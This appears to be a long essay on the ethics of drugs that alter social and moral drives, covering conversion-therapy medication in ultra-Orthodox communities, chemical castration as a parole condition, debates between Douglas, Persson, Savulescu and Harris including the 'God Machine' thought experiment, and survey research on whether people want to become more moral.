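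According to The Jewish Independent (2021), Tali Vishne, a psychiatrist featured in that investigation, confirmed two years later that she sometimes prescribes drugs to suppress sexual desire. In the New York area, a Longreads reporter interviewed 20 Hasidic Jews who had all been sent to the same five or six psychiatrists, some for masturbation or same-sex attraction.

These accounts come mainly from people who were unhappy with their treatment, so they cannot show how common the practice is or how many patients were glad of it. But the psychiatrists' own statements confirm that some doctors prescribe drugs for this purpose, although some ultra-Orthodox commenters dismissed the 2012 report as "urban legends".

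Earp asks what a young gay student should do if he cannot leave his community and his orientation causes him "daily, excruciating suffering". Earp thinks the community is ill, not the patient, but that changing it will take a long time. He would let adults decide for themselves whether to be treated, but would not let anyone impose treatment on children.

Bonne's change of mind is awkward for the case for anti-love drugs, because Earp and colleagues want all of medicine to put well-being before diagnosis. Bonne's old rule of requiring a diagnosis at least gave him a reason to turn a rabbi away. Under the new rule, a student qualifies for treatment because he is miserable, even if his community is the cause. Only his consent protects him, and it protects him little when a yeshiva supervisor is in the room.

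### Can an option harm people who refuse it?

In 2014, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu published "Brave New Love", an article about high-tech conversion therapy whose main case is a gay yeshiva student. They argued that a consenting adult could be justified in using such a treatment under strict conditions, although its use might help keep oppressive norms in place.

Delmas (2014) replies in *Three Harms of "Conversion" Therapy* that nobody should develop an effective treatment, because its existence would harm gay, lesbian and bisexual people in a society that favours heterosexuals. First, families and clergy would press them to take it, some out of intolerance and others out of real concern. Second, anyone who refused would have to justify staying gay. At present nobody can reasonably ask a gay man why he hasn't changed, but if he could change, people would hold him responsible for his choice.

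Delmas takes her third harm from the philosopher Ann Cudd, who calls it "oppression by choice". Each gay person might be better off converting, given how society treats gay people. But if enough did, those who remained gay would be fewer and face more stigma, giving them a stronger reason to convert too. The group could therefore end up worse off even if each person's decision was sensible.

The existence of a treatment might also weaken a popular argument for gay rights. Vierra and Earp (2015), in *Born this way?*, point out that the movement has largely answered discrimination by saying that people do not choose their orientation. If a drug could change it, this answer would fail.

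A better argument is that gay rights need not depend on whether orientation can change, since people can change their religion and most liberal societies still forbid religious discrimination. Delmas could accept this, because she calls the lack of control over orientation the most persuasive basis for equal respect "under oppressive conditions". That is a claim about what convinces hostile people, and a sound argument would not protect anyone from them if they ignored it.

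Defenders of the technology can reply that a drug's effects depend on how society regulates it. Earp and colleagues mention Gupta's proposals to restrict what drug companies may do and to change how medical schools teach. Such rules could stop a company from advertising a cure for homosexuality, but they would leave room for family pressure, such as a mother begging her son to take it.

They can also object that Delmas asks the suffering student to go without relief for the sake of other people. She thinks the harms to the group "dwarf" the benefits to individuals, but she does not measure either. If very few people wanted the treatment and it relieved extreme distress, the balance might be different. Bradfield (2021), in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, asks whether safe and effective conversion could ever be permissible in "limited urgent situations", and thinks the answer requires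 closely examining both the individual's circumstances and their society.

Delmas's objection depends on the existence of prejudice, so it would lose most of its force in a society without it. Philosophers distinguish between ideal theory, which asks what a fully just society would be like, and non-ideal theory, which asks what to do in an unjust one. *Sexual Reorientation in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Delmas and Aas, 2018) applies this distinction to sexual reorientation. In a just society few people would have a reason to want the drug, so allowing it would be most useful in the societies where doing so is most dangerous.

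It also matters whether a technology adds attractions or removes them. *Expanding the Romantic Circle* considers an imaginary technology that would make people care less about a partner's looks, which might lead some of them to become attracted to more than one gender. The article takes seriously the fear that orientation-changing technology could shrink and isolate queer populations, but argues that this one would not, because it would add attractions without removing any.

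It would be difficult to ban only the use that Delmas fears. SSRIs are already used for other purposes. If scientists ever made a drug that could end Bonnie's love for Rob, it would presumably also end a man's love for his boyfriend. He would still be attracted to men, but his family could demand that he take it again each time he fell in love. Delmas's argument is about sexual orientation, but if it also ruled out this drug, women like Bonnie would be unable to use it.

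### Drugs as a condition of release

Some American courts and parole systems pressure offenders directly. Earp and colleagues note that sex offenders are sometimes offered testosterone-lowering drugs as a condition of parole. The dispute is about whether a prisoner can freely agree to a drug when refusing it means staying in prison. The norm behind the pressure is not mistaken, since a desire to abuse children is dangerous in any society.

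Defenders say that offering a prisoner early release if he takes the drug only gives him another option. If he was lawfully sentenced to ten years and the state offers to release him after six, he can refuse and be no worse off than before. Critics answer that few people could refuse, and that a choice between prison and a drug with serious side effects is not free.

Whether the parole condition is a threat or an offer depends on what would have happened without it. If the board would have released the man after six years anyway, the new condition takes away something he could have expected, and works as a threat. If he would have served all ten years, it is a real offer, though perhaps an exploitative one. A prisoner often cannot tell which it is, because he does not know what the board would otherwise have decided.

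In 2013, Thomas Douglas and colleagues defended these offers without relying on valid consent. They argued that critics care about consent because they care about autonomy, and that the offer will often increase an offender's autonomy by giving him a way out of prison and perhaps freeing him somewhat from desires that dominate him. Their argument is most convincing for a man who dislikes his desires, because a man who is content with them gains freedom of movement but loses a part of his life that he valued.

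The two men might sign the same form, even though one wants to be rid of the desire and the other only wants to go home. Someone can therefore give informed, and perhaps even free, consent to a drug without acting on a second-order desire. Unlike the help-seeking men in the Swedish degarelix trial, a prisoner who wants parole has good reason to report that his urges have gone, and to stop taking the drug when supervision ends.

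In England and Wales, Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, announced in May 2025 that a pilot scheme offering such drugs to sex offenders would expand to 20 prisons. She also said she was exploring whether the treatment could be made mandatory. If it were, offenders' consent would not be required, so the question of whether they gave it freely would no longer arise. Doctors would also face the question Reches raised in Israel of whether they are working for the patient or for someone else.

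### Treating the person or changing the society

Sociologists use "medicalization" for the spread of medical ideas and treatments to parts of life previously outside medicine. A common worry is that it turns social problems into individual ones. Earp and colleagues quote the social scientist Barbara Wootton, who said it is always "easier to put up a clinic than to pull down a slum".

A story from the writer Jonah Lehrer illustrates the worry. A woman taking antidepressants told her psychiatrist that the drug was working very well. She was still married to the same alcoholic, she said, but now she could tolerate him. Diana Aurenque and Christopher McDougall make a similar point about domestic abuse. They think the first step should be to alert the authorities and put the woman in touch with legal and social services, not to drug her "into unfeeling".

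Earp and colleagues reply that societies can pursue both political change and medical treatment. They cite the philosopher Laura Purdy, who agrees that political action would protect women's health better than medicine but points out that some women would need medical help even in the best circumstances. They also cite Matthis Synofzik's argument that a treatment need not match the cause of a problem. For example, people who are sad for social reasons often feel better after a run or a piece of chocolate, which act on the body.

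This is a good reply in Bonnie's case. A drug that helped her leave Rob would not stop the police from arresting him, and she might find it easier to testify once she no longer loved him. But for the yeshiva students, treatment makes reform less likely, because each student who quietly takes the pills is one fewer who complains, and his rabbis then have less reason to change. Treatment likewise gave Lehrer's patient less reason to leave.

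Earp and colleagues cite homosexuality as evidence that people can resist medicalization. Psychiatrists treated it as a disorder until the 1970s, when pressure from outside the profession, much of it from gay people, helped change their minds. But if an effective drug had existed in the 1950s, many of those who later campaigned might have taken it, and might have been sincerely grateful.

### A wish that comes from wanting to belong

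A person's gratitude and sincerity are poor evidence that their wish is free from social pressure. Suissa, a former conversion therapy patient, told Ynetnews that the hardest part was "that I really wanted the change. I believed in it." It led to depression and thoughts of suicide, and Suissa eventually stopped the treatment and came out.

By the usual test, Suissa's wish to change was a second-order desire, so it had a claim to be the considered view of the person as a whole. But wanting to belong to a family and a community is itself a social drive, and someone who wants this badly enough will want to get rid of anything that threatens it, including another desire. The conflict is then between two social drives, and one looks like a higher judgement only because it has produced a desire about the other.

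We can't dismiss a second-order desire just because it has social origins, though. A man who is ashamed of his own cruelty probably learned that shame from other people, and few people would say he should ignore it. A more useful test is whether the desire would survive if the penalty disappeared. Would the student still want to lose his attraction to men if his parents accepted him and he could marry a man without losing his friends? If he would, because he believes that God forbids it whatever his parents think, then Earp and colleagues have a strong case for respecting his decision. If he would not, his parents' acceptance would help him more than a drug.

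He may not know the answer. He could learn more by spending time with people who are both religious and openly gay, such as the members of Havruta, an Israeli support group for religious gay men. But the community that created his wish can also keep him from testing it, because a student under close supervision may not be able to meet them.

A drug could also end his conflict by making him care less about what the community thinks of him. He would keep his attraction to men and lose much of his distress. None of the rabbis in these reports asked a psychiatrist for such a drug. They would probably see it as an attack on the student's character, but a man who had left the community might wish he had taken it years earlier.

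## Would more empathy or less aggression make people morally better?

Either change would improve some people and make others worse. More empathy can make a selfish person more helpful, but it can lead a kind person to favour someone they can see over many people in greater need. A man who hits people at the slightest provocation would be better with less aggression, but anger also protects victims and discourages cheats.

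In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), Specker, Focquaert and colleagues reviewed 85 articles from the first six years of the debate and sorted their arguments into six groups. Writers disagree about whether people need moral bioenhancement, whether they could agree on what it should involve, whether it is feasible, whether drugs are a worse means than education, how it would affect a person's freedom and identity, and how it would affect society. Almost every argument is opposed by another. For example, some writers think people are bad by nature and need more than education, while the bioethicist John Harris thinks evolution has already given them a vigorous sense of justice.

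The two 2008 papers that started the debate reach very different conclusions, so an objection to one may do little to weaken the other.

### Better motives for one person

Douglas defends a modest conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some emotions are bad motives, or interfere with good ones. Douglas calls them counter-moral emotions.
2. Weakening a counter-moral emotion can leave a person with better motives, taken in sum.
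3. People have a moral reason to give themselves better motives.
4. If someone freely chooses a drug that does this, for the best of reasons and with no side effects, no objection outweighs that reason.
5. It would therefore be permissible to take the drug.

Douglas needs only one counter-example to the view that enhancement is always wrong, so he can assume there are no side effects or coercion, which would be the main worries about any real drug.

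Douglas proposes weakening bad emotions instead of strengthening good ones, which avoids the dispute between followers of Hume and Kant about what makes a motive good. Racial aversion, for example, interferes with both sympathy and reasoning, so both camps should welcome less of it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) describes James, a judge who grew up among racists. James knows that his upbringing still inclines him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and a drug could reduce this bias.

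Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, doubts that this is the right kind of remedy. He thinks racial aversion probably rests on false beliefs, so the obvious treatment is education. Douglas replies that painkillers relieve pain without healing the injury, and that gradual exposure can reduce a person's fear of spiders even if they still wrongly believe spiders are poisonous. He also cites research in which people's automatic racial bias did not correlate with their stereotyped beliefs.

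James's case supports Douglas's argument, because James already knows his aversion is wrong and still feels it. Education would do more for a judge who is unaware of his bias, but that judge would have no reason to ask for the drug.

### Better motives for everyone

Persson and Savulescu are concerned with survival, and their conclusion is much more demanding:

1. Human altruism evolved in small groups, so people care mainly about their families, their associates and the near future.
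2. Modern technology lets people harm distant strangers and future generations, and may soon let one person kill millions.
3. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
4. Moral education has improved people far too slowly to keep pace with technology.
5. We should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and use them if they are safe and effective.

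Harris quotes their 2008 paper as adding that safe and effective moral enhancement "would be compulsory".

He calls absurd Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to do harm than good. His counterexample is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people, and so probably saved them all in moments. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card and stands only while all or most of them stay in place. The worst harm, which they call Ultimate Harm, would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They argue that nobody can do an equal amount of good, because saving the world today does not guarantee that it will survive tomorrow.

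They are right about single acts, but this doesn't show that people need better motives. As they acknowledge, laws and security measures already discourage pilots and chefs from killing the people in their care. Their argument also depends on the claim that such measures will not keep up with technology.

In *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, Ahlskog (2017) separates two dangers that Persson and Savulescu treat together. Climate change results from billions of mildly selfish choices, so a small improvement in most people would help. But one malevolent person could deliberately release a virus, however kind everyone else had become. Preventing this would require morally enhancing everyone, including the people least likely to volunteer, so the case for compulsion comes mainly from weapons of mass destruction.

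The treatment also fits the problem worst here. Harris points out that Persson and Savulescu want to eliminate the risk, but moral enhancement could at best reduce malevolence and would not prevent accidents. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that a global village will have "global village idiots", and that just one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient. But guarding plutonium and dangerous viruses more closely would reduce the same risk without altering the mind of every person on Earth.

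The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) points out that if human morality is as defective as Persson and Savulescu believe, the people who design a compulsory programme will build their own defects into it. Enhancing the designers first would not help, because someone unenhanced would have to decide how. Flawed adults run schools too, but pupils can grow up to reject what their teachers told them. A drug that changed what people cared about might make that kind of rejection less likely.

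Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to hold back drugs that improve thinking until moral enhancement is ready, which he says would slow medical research and lead to more deaths. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would also slow research on moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu say they don't recommend waiting, because they want some of the faster science to go into finding moral enhancers. They do think faster science is worse in one respect, because it gives more people access to dangerous weapons.

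### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still not do it. If a drug removed that ability, good conduct would no longer be a choice, and "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes. He favours pursuing moral improvement through education and through drugs that improve thinking in general, but objects to changing people's emotions directly.

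Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement would leave people some freedom on either view of free will. If people can be free even when prior causes settle everything they decide, enhancement only changes the causes so that people more often do what they believe is right, and they remain as free as before. If people are free only because nothing fully settles their decisions, then no drug can fully settle them either, and some freedom to fall will remain.

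This dilemma proves too much, because it would also show that brainwashing takes away nobody's freedom. Their more useful point is that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now. A gentle woman may be psychologically unable to torture a child, but we don't usually think she is less free than a man who is tempted to. If a drug made the man respond to the child's suffering as she does, Harris would have to explain why that response made him less free when it doesn't make her less free.

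Douglas goes further and argues that a drug could make someone freer. James does not choose to feel averse to black defendants, and the feeling gets in the way of the fair judgements he is trying to make. Weakening it would remove an obstacle inside him.

Even if a drug did restrict freedom, the loss might be worthwhile. *Moral Neuroenhancement*, by Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, gives the example of a man who knows he will be tempted to commit murder on certain days. It seems he should ask a friend to lock him in his room. Pugh (2017) likewise argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than people doing right.

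The man in the locked room chose to restrict his own freedom, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Harris's objection is therefore much more serious for drugs that the law requires people to take than for the voluntary enhancement that Douglas defends.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer that takes away some of people's freedom to do wrong, to find out how much that freedom is worth. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes this "God Machine" as monitoring everyone's thoughts and able to change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. If a man is about to decide to kill someone, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea, but it doesn't intervene if he is about to steal something small.

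Most people would never have decided to commit murder, so the machine would never change their decisions about it. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people remain responsible, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly, but you decide rightly without its help. You could not have decided otherwise, but you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else who made the same decision for the same reasons.

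Harris compares this to sitting in a room that you do not know is locked. Persson and Savulescu agree that you are not free to leave, but say that you stay freely if you want to stay and never try the door.

The comparison does not apply to the would-be murderer, because the machine overrules him. Persson and Savulescu defend this interference by arguing that his freedom to kill is worth far less than his victim's life. Harris objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They also quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about parents who abused their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

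This is a strong reply about the worst crimes, but other objections do not depend on valuing crime. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people would no longer have good grounds to praise anyone for refraining from a gross wrong. If a man considers killing his brother and then drops the idea, neither of them can tell whether he changed his own mind or the machine changed it. Frankfurt's example may show that some people would still deserve praise, but nobody would know which people did.

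*Better living through chemistry* objects that the God Machine would make people unfree even if it rarely intervened. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not living under someone else's power. On this view, a slave whose master always lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Whoever controlled the God Machine would have the same power over everyone.

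Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would permanently forbid some acts and permanently permit others, and the machine would change the minds of assembly members who were about to alter this. They justify this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, as Germany did in 1933. These permanent rules would protect people from a future tyrant, but the people who first set them would have power over every later generation.

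The God Machine does not improve anyone's motives, and Persson and Savulescu do not count it as moral enhancement. If it erased a man's plan to kill his brother, he would still hate his brother. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it prevented people from choosing to try to be good. The machine prevents this in the gravest cases, but a drug that strengthened sympathy need not, since a more sympathetic man could still decide to do wrong. We therefore learn more from the thought experiment about compulsion than about changing social drives.

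### One victim or many

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that a drug that increased empathy would be the wrong drug, even if it were safe and people took it willingly. He means emotional empathy. Persson and Savulescu (2017) report in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that Bloom thinks it works like a spotlight, making people care about someone here and now but leaving them insensitive to everyone else. It favours people who are familiar or attractive, takes no account of how many people are affected, and can fuel violence by making people angry on behalf of their own side.

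The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes similar objections. He cites an experiment in which people read about a woman waiting for medical treatment and overwhelmingly chose to move her ahead of others in greater need.

An invented case shows how more empathy could lead to a worse decision. A hospital board member has to choose between spending the same money on an operation that would give a six-year-old girl another year of life and on ventilation repairs that would prevent about three deaths, though nobody can say whose. She has seen the girl's photograph. If her concern for the girl has a strength of 4 and her concern for the unknown patients has a strength of 5, she votes for the repairs.

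Then she takes a drug that doubles her empathy for anyone she can picture. Her concern for the girl rises to 8, while her concern for the others, whom she can't picture, stays at 5, so she votes for the operation. Her empathy has increased, but her choice will lead to about three more deaths.

A drug that doubled her concern for everyone would not have this effect. The strengths would be 8 and 10, so she would still choose the repairs. But if she had favoured the girl to begin with, the drug would not have corrected her mistake. More concern for everyone changes her decision only when other people's needs compete with something else, such as her wish for a new boardroom.

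Ahlskog makes a related point with a mathematical model in which a person divides limited money, time or effort among themselves, their close circle and everyone else. Three motives determine the shares. In a simple version, with invented numbers, a woman divides £910 a month in proportion to the strength of each motive. Her self-interest has a strength of 6, her concern for family and friends 3, and her concern for everyone else 1.

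| Change in her motives | Herself | Family and friends | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £546 | £273 | £91 |
| Concern for family and friends doubles | £420 | £420 | £70 |
| Self-interest halves | £390 | £390 | £130 |

When she cares more about her family, strangers get £21 less, even though she cares about them as much as before. If she instead becomes less self-interested, both her family and strangers gain. Ahlskog therefore proposes reducing self-interest instead of increasing empathy, perhaps through meditation or psychedelic drugs, which seem to weaken a person's sense of being separate from the world.

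Ahlskog accepts that the proposal would not work for someone with no concern for others, because weakening self-interest only gives more influence to concern that is already there. It would be bad for a woman who already gives way to a violent husband. In this version of the model, it also leaves favouritism unchanged, since the family still gets three times as much as everyone else.

### Can reflection correct empathy?

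Persson and Savulescu accept most of Bloom's criticisms. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, they say people's sympathy stays at about the same level whether they think of one person suffering or a hundred. But they believe reason can correct empathy, because people can choose whom to empathise with.

Persson and Savulescu start with a person's concern for their own future. If you learn that you will be in acute pain later today, you immediately imagine it and look for a way out. Pain next year hardly troubles you, but you can remind yourself that it will be just as real and make yourself imagine it. You can do the same for a stranger whose appearance puts you off. For a large group, you can imagine one member's suffering and remind yourself that the others' suffering is just as real. Persson and Savulescu admit that this will never make people care about others in proportion to their numbers,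 but they think it is better than having no empathy.

This dispute is partly about what "empathy" means. Persson and Savulescu use the word for vividly imagining what someone feels, whereas Bloom uses it for feeling it too. People can direct their imagination more easily than their feelings, which may explain why Persson and Savulescu have more faith that empathy can be controlled. Their defence therefore only indirectly supports using a drug like MDMA, which makes people feel more. They do think it might be desirable to enhance empathy with drugs, provided that reflection still guided it.

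The disagreement is about whether people need empathy to care about others. Bloom thinks concern and compassion are enough. Persson and Savulescu object that these have the same biases as empathy, which they take as a sign that empathy produces concern and compassion. Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy and its discontents*, agree that compassion deserves as much distrust as empathy. But shared biases are weak evidence that empathy produces compassion. People may pay more attention to someone they can see, which would affect empathy and compassion alike.

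People can also show concern without empathy. You might grab a stranger who is about to step in front of a bus before you have had time to imagine anything. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this is a habit left over from earlier empathy. They may be right, but they could say the same about any example of kindness without empathy, which makes the claim hard to test.

In practice, they and Bloom want much the same thing. Bloom says that if he were designing a child, he would be wary of removing empathy, but would make sure reason could direct and override it. Neither side recommends a drug that only strengthens empathy.

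### What anger is good for

Douglas himself says that impulsive aggression may be exactly what you need if you are attacked or see someone else attacked in the street. He counts aggression as counter-moral only for some people in some circumstances.

Harris draws on an essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson to argue that strong aversions are part of morality. If someone tortured a person you loved, you ought to feel more than mild disapproval. Harris doubts that any drug could weaken aversion to the innocent without also weakening aversion to the wicked. Persson and Savulescu agree that offenders may not change unless someone gets angry with them. But they think anger should be proportionate to the offence, and they deny that a moral life requires low empathy or high physical aggression.

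Anger also makes it costly to cheat. Douglas considers an example in which Jack and Jim are the only fishermen in a bay. They agree to limit their catches so that the fish can recover. Jim is selfish and cannot see how much Jack catches, but he knows Jack's motives. His payoffs are as follows:

| | Jim keeps the agreement | Jim overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jack keeps the agreement | 10 | 11 |
| Jack overfishes | 5 | 1 |

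Jim expects a greedy Jack to overfish, so he does better by holding back himself. But if Jack always keeps his word, Jim can gain a point by cheating him. A drug that made Jack more honest would therefore make Jim behave worse.

Douglas replies that one person's goodness can also lead others to cooperate. If his partner were honest, another selfish fisherman, Sam, would get 10 for keeping the agreement and 9 for overfishing, so he would keep it. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement probably would not increase cheating overall. But showing that both kinds of case are possible does not establish this, because the overall effect depends on how common each kind is.

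Jim can exploit Jack because nothing Jim does will provoke Jack. Jim gains only one point by cheating, so he would keep the agreement if he expected Jack to find out and retaliate in a way that lost him two. Persson and Savulescu call this readiness to return harm for harm and favour for favour a tit-for-tat strategy, and they trace the sense of justice to it. Volunteers on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. If everyone accepted unfair offers, selfish people would have no reason to make fair ones, even though accepting them may look like kindness.

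This doesn't mean that people have the right amount of anger now. Persson and Savulescu point out that a person can be furious at an opponent for winning a fair game. Prinz wants moral outrage to replace empathy, but they object that parents can teach children to be outraged by almost anything, such as working on a Sunday. To tell whether their outrage makes sense, the children would have to ask whether anyone was harmed, and they may not care about the answer unless they can empathise with the victim.

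Empathy and anger also affect each other. People who empathise only with a victim become angrier at the offender, but they calm down if they empathise with the offender too. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in November 2025 notes more generally that enhancements alter particular traits and so involve trade-offs. Becoming more altruistic but less able to look after oneself may not be an improvement.

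### Controlling a feeling instead of changing its strength

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu would rather improve people's control over their moral emotions than strengthen or weaken any particular emotion. This takes judgement as well as self-control, because people have to recognise, consciously or not, when a feeling is called for. With such control, the hospital board member could set aside the girl's photograph while she voted, and still feel for the girl's parents when she met them. Jack could stay calm if Jim caught one fish too many by accident, and get angry if Jim did it on purpose.

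This is similar to what the philosopher G. Owen Schaefer calls indirect moral enhancement. Schaefer worries that if a state gave everyone the same motives or beliefs, nobody would be left to challenge conventional opinion, and moral progress would stop. He would rather help people reason well, overcome their biases and act on their own judgement, without deciding in advance what they should conclude.

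However, control can also serve bad ends. A torturer who could turn off his empathy at will would be more effective. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu can answer that he lacks the ability to recognise when empathy is called for. But a drug might improve people's ability to suppress feelings without making them wiser about when to do it.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu therefore want people to use such a drug only alongside ordinary moral education. The drug should leave users able to reflect on what they learn, and users should give valid consent after thorough research into its risks. The three authors do not claim that any existing drug meets these conditions. Their nearest precedents are coming-of-age rituals that use hallucinogens, and ceremonies in which a shaman teaches people who have drunk the plant brew ayahuasca. In these rituals and ceremonies, the drug is supposed to make people more receptive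 to a lesson. If it does, its moral value depends on the lesson, and elders could use it just as effectively to teach cruelty or blind obedience.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks moral enhancement is more likely to succeed when it corrects a specific defect, such as a psychopath's lack of empathy, than when it tries to make ordinary people unusually good. To rise above the normal range, a person would have to change several dispositions at once and keep them in balance. Specker and colleagues also recommend focusing on treatments for individuals with moral pathologies. They complain that many writers overestimate what is feasible and pay remarkably little attention to safety.

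Following their advice would make the debate more realistic, though choosing a specific target does not guarantee success, as the trial of sertraline in violent men showed. It would also mean giving up Persson and Savulescu's hope of improving humanity as a whole.

### Would a drug cheapen moral improvement?

Some critics of enhancement think drugs make achievements less valuable. A climber who takes a helicopter to the summit has not achieved what someone who climbed there has. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) sets out this objection and applies it to morality. It has two premises:

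1. An achievement is valuable or praiseworthy only if the person reached it through substantial effort and ability of their own.
2. Someone who uses an enhancer relies less on their own effort and ability.

If both are true, a person who becomes kinder by taking a pill deserves less credit than one who worked at it. The philosopher Michael Sandel has said of enhancement in general that the credit belongs to the pharmacist.

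Gordon and colleagues accept that the objection may have some force against a drug that made people better by itself, but they consider such drugs unrealistic. They think more plausible enhancers would only help a person who was already trying to improve. A psychedelic might make someone more open to a moral lesson, for instance, or a virtual-reality programme might help them see a situation from another person's point of view. The user would still have to think about the experience and change how they lived, so most of the achievement would be theirs. Gordon and colleagues say this assumes the technologies work roughly as advertised, which researchers have yet to establish.

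Their reply works best for people who already want to improve. A callous man who sees nothing wrong with himself will not put in the effort, and the objection applies to any drug that could change him without it.

But credit may not matter much. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to a rally against Jews moving into his city. The behaviour of the other protesters sickens him, and he comes home with much less hatred. He did not set out to become a better man and deserves no praise for the change, but his motives have improved. A father who stops beating his children because of a pill may deserve less praise than one who stops through years of effort, but his children benefit just as much.

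## Which social traits would people agree to change, and for what reasons?

People say they would rather improve their memory or feel less anxious than become kinder, and they are warier of taking a pill than of changing in other ways. Researchers have asked mostly about strengthening social drives. Evidence about wanting to weaken one comes largely from individual cases, such as a woman who wished she could get over her abusive former partner.

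Philosophers have argued at length about whether a father who beats his children should agree to take a pill that would make him stop. A smaller group of psychologists and ethicists has tried to find out whether people would agree to take such a pill.

### Pills for kindness

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, report four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. In one, participants rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity and said whether they were willing to enhance it. According to *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications*, they rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as most fundamental. Carter (2015), in *Putting a Price on Empathy*, reports that only 13% would enhance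 their empathy and 9% their kindness, the two lowest shares for any trait.

Participants mentioned authenticity more than any other worry, and it is also a recurring concern in the philosophical debate about love drugs. When they considered whether to ban enhancements, however, they thought about fairness in competition rather than authenticity. People who found an enhancement morally acceptable tended to want it legal, but finding it acceptable did not predict whether they would take it. Douglas might therefore convince someone that a kindness pill is permissible and should be legal without making them more likely to take it.

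In an experiment by Riis and colleagues, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait when an advertisement described the drug as enabling the self instead of enhancing it, and their usual preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared. The makers of the antidepressant Paxil already used a similar slogan, "Paxil gets you back to being you". Carter points out that the trait in this experiment was social comfort, meaning ease with new people, which participants considered less fundamental than kindness. The same wording might not make people want a drug that increases kindness. Still, if an advertisement's wording can remove people's reluctance, that reluctance can't be a very settled objection to changing oneself.

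A simpler explanation for the low figures is that people think they are already kind enough. Students can learn from exams that their memory is poor, but nobody grades them on kindness. Someone who turns down a pill may also still hope to become kinder some other way.

### Wanting to be better by any means

Reynolds (2020) cites a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five", the broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, that psychologists use to describe personality. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits, and 958 others who knew them well how much they wanted those people to change. Participants had less desire to change their honesty, compassion and fairness than their anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin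 accounted for people's current ratings on each trait.

The acquaintances wanted much the same changes as the participants did, but less strongly, even though they would benefit from any increase in the participants' compassion.

In *What's In It for Me?* (November 2025), Jessie Sun and Jonathan Berman, a marketing professor, examined why people put moral traits last. Their main studies had 252, 303 and 301 participants in the UK. The results suggested that people did so because they believed they were already highly moral and expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. The ranking was not explained by how hard people thought moral traits were to change, or by how much they thought changing one trait would alter the rest of their character.

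London Business School's *What's in it for me?* adds that participants expected to gain more from traits such as intelligence, efficiency and creativity than from becoming more moral, though they did not expect to lose anything by becoming more moral. Sun and Berman included self-sacrifice in their definition of morality in the first experiment, then removed it for the next in case it was putting people off.

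This seems to contradict Riis and colleagues, whose participants avoided changing the traits most central to them. But Sun and Berman measured centrality by asking how improving one trait would change others, not whether participants would still feel like themselves. They also did not ask about drugs. Both results could be right if people have little interest in becoming kinder because they see no need to, but would also object to a pill for it as inauthentic.

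In another study by Sun and colleagues, 952 people described changes they could make to become morally better. Sun explains in an interview with Woolston (2023), *Study examines what drives good deeds*, that they were more motivated to make changes they expected to benefit from themselves. Many wanted to be fairer or more compassionate, but they saw drawbacks in being more honest (Washington University in St. Louis, *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*).

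Pride may also make people reluctant to change their moral traits. Leach and Iyer, reviewing research on moral improvement, argue that people like to see themselves as good and consistent, and that this can outweigh their wish to become better. A man who says he wants to be less cruel has to admit that he is cruel, which is more uncomfortable than admitting that he is disorganised.

### What people count as the real self

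Kindness seems closer to the self than memory does. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In different versions, he comes out of surgery with his mind intact, or he loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they disagreed that he was still Jim, from 1 to 7. The average was 2.3 when his mind was intact, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

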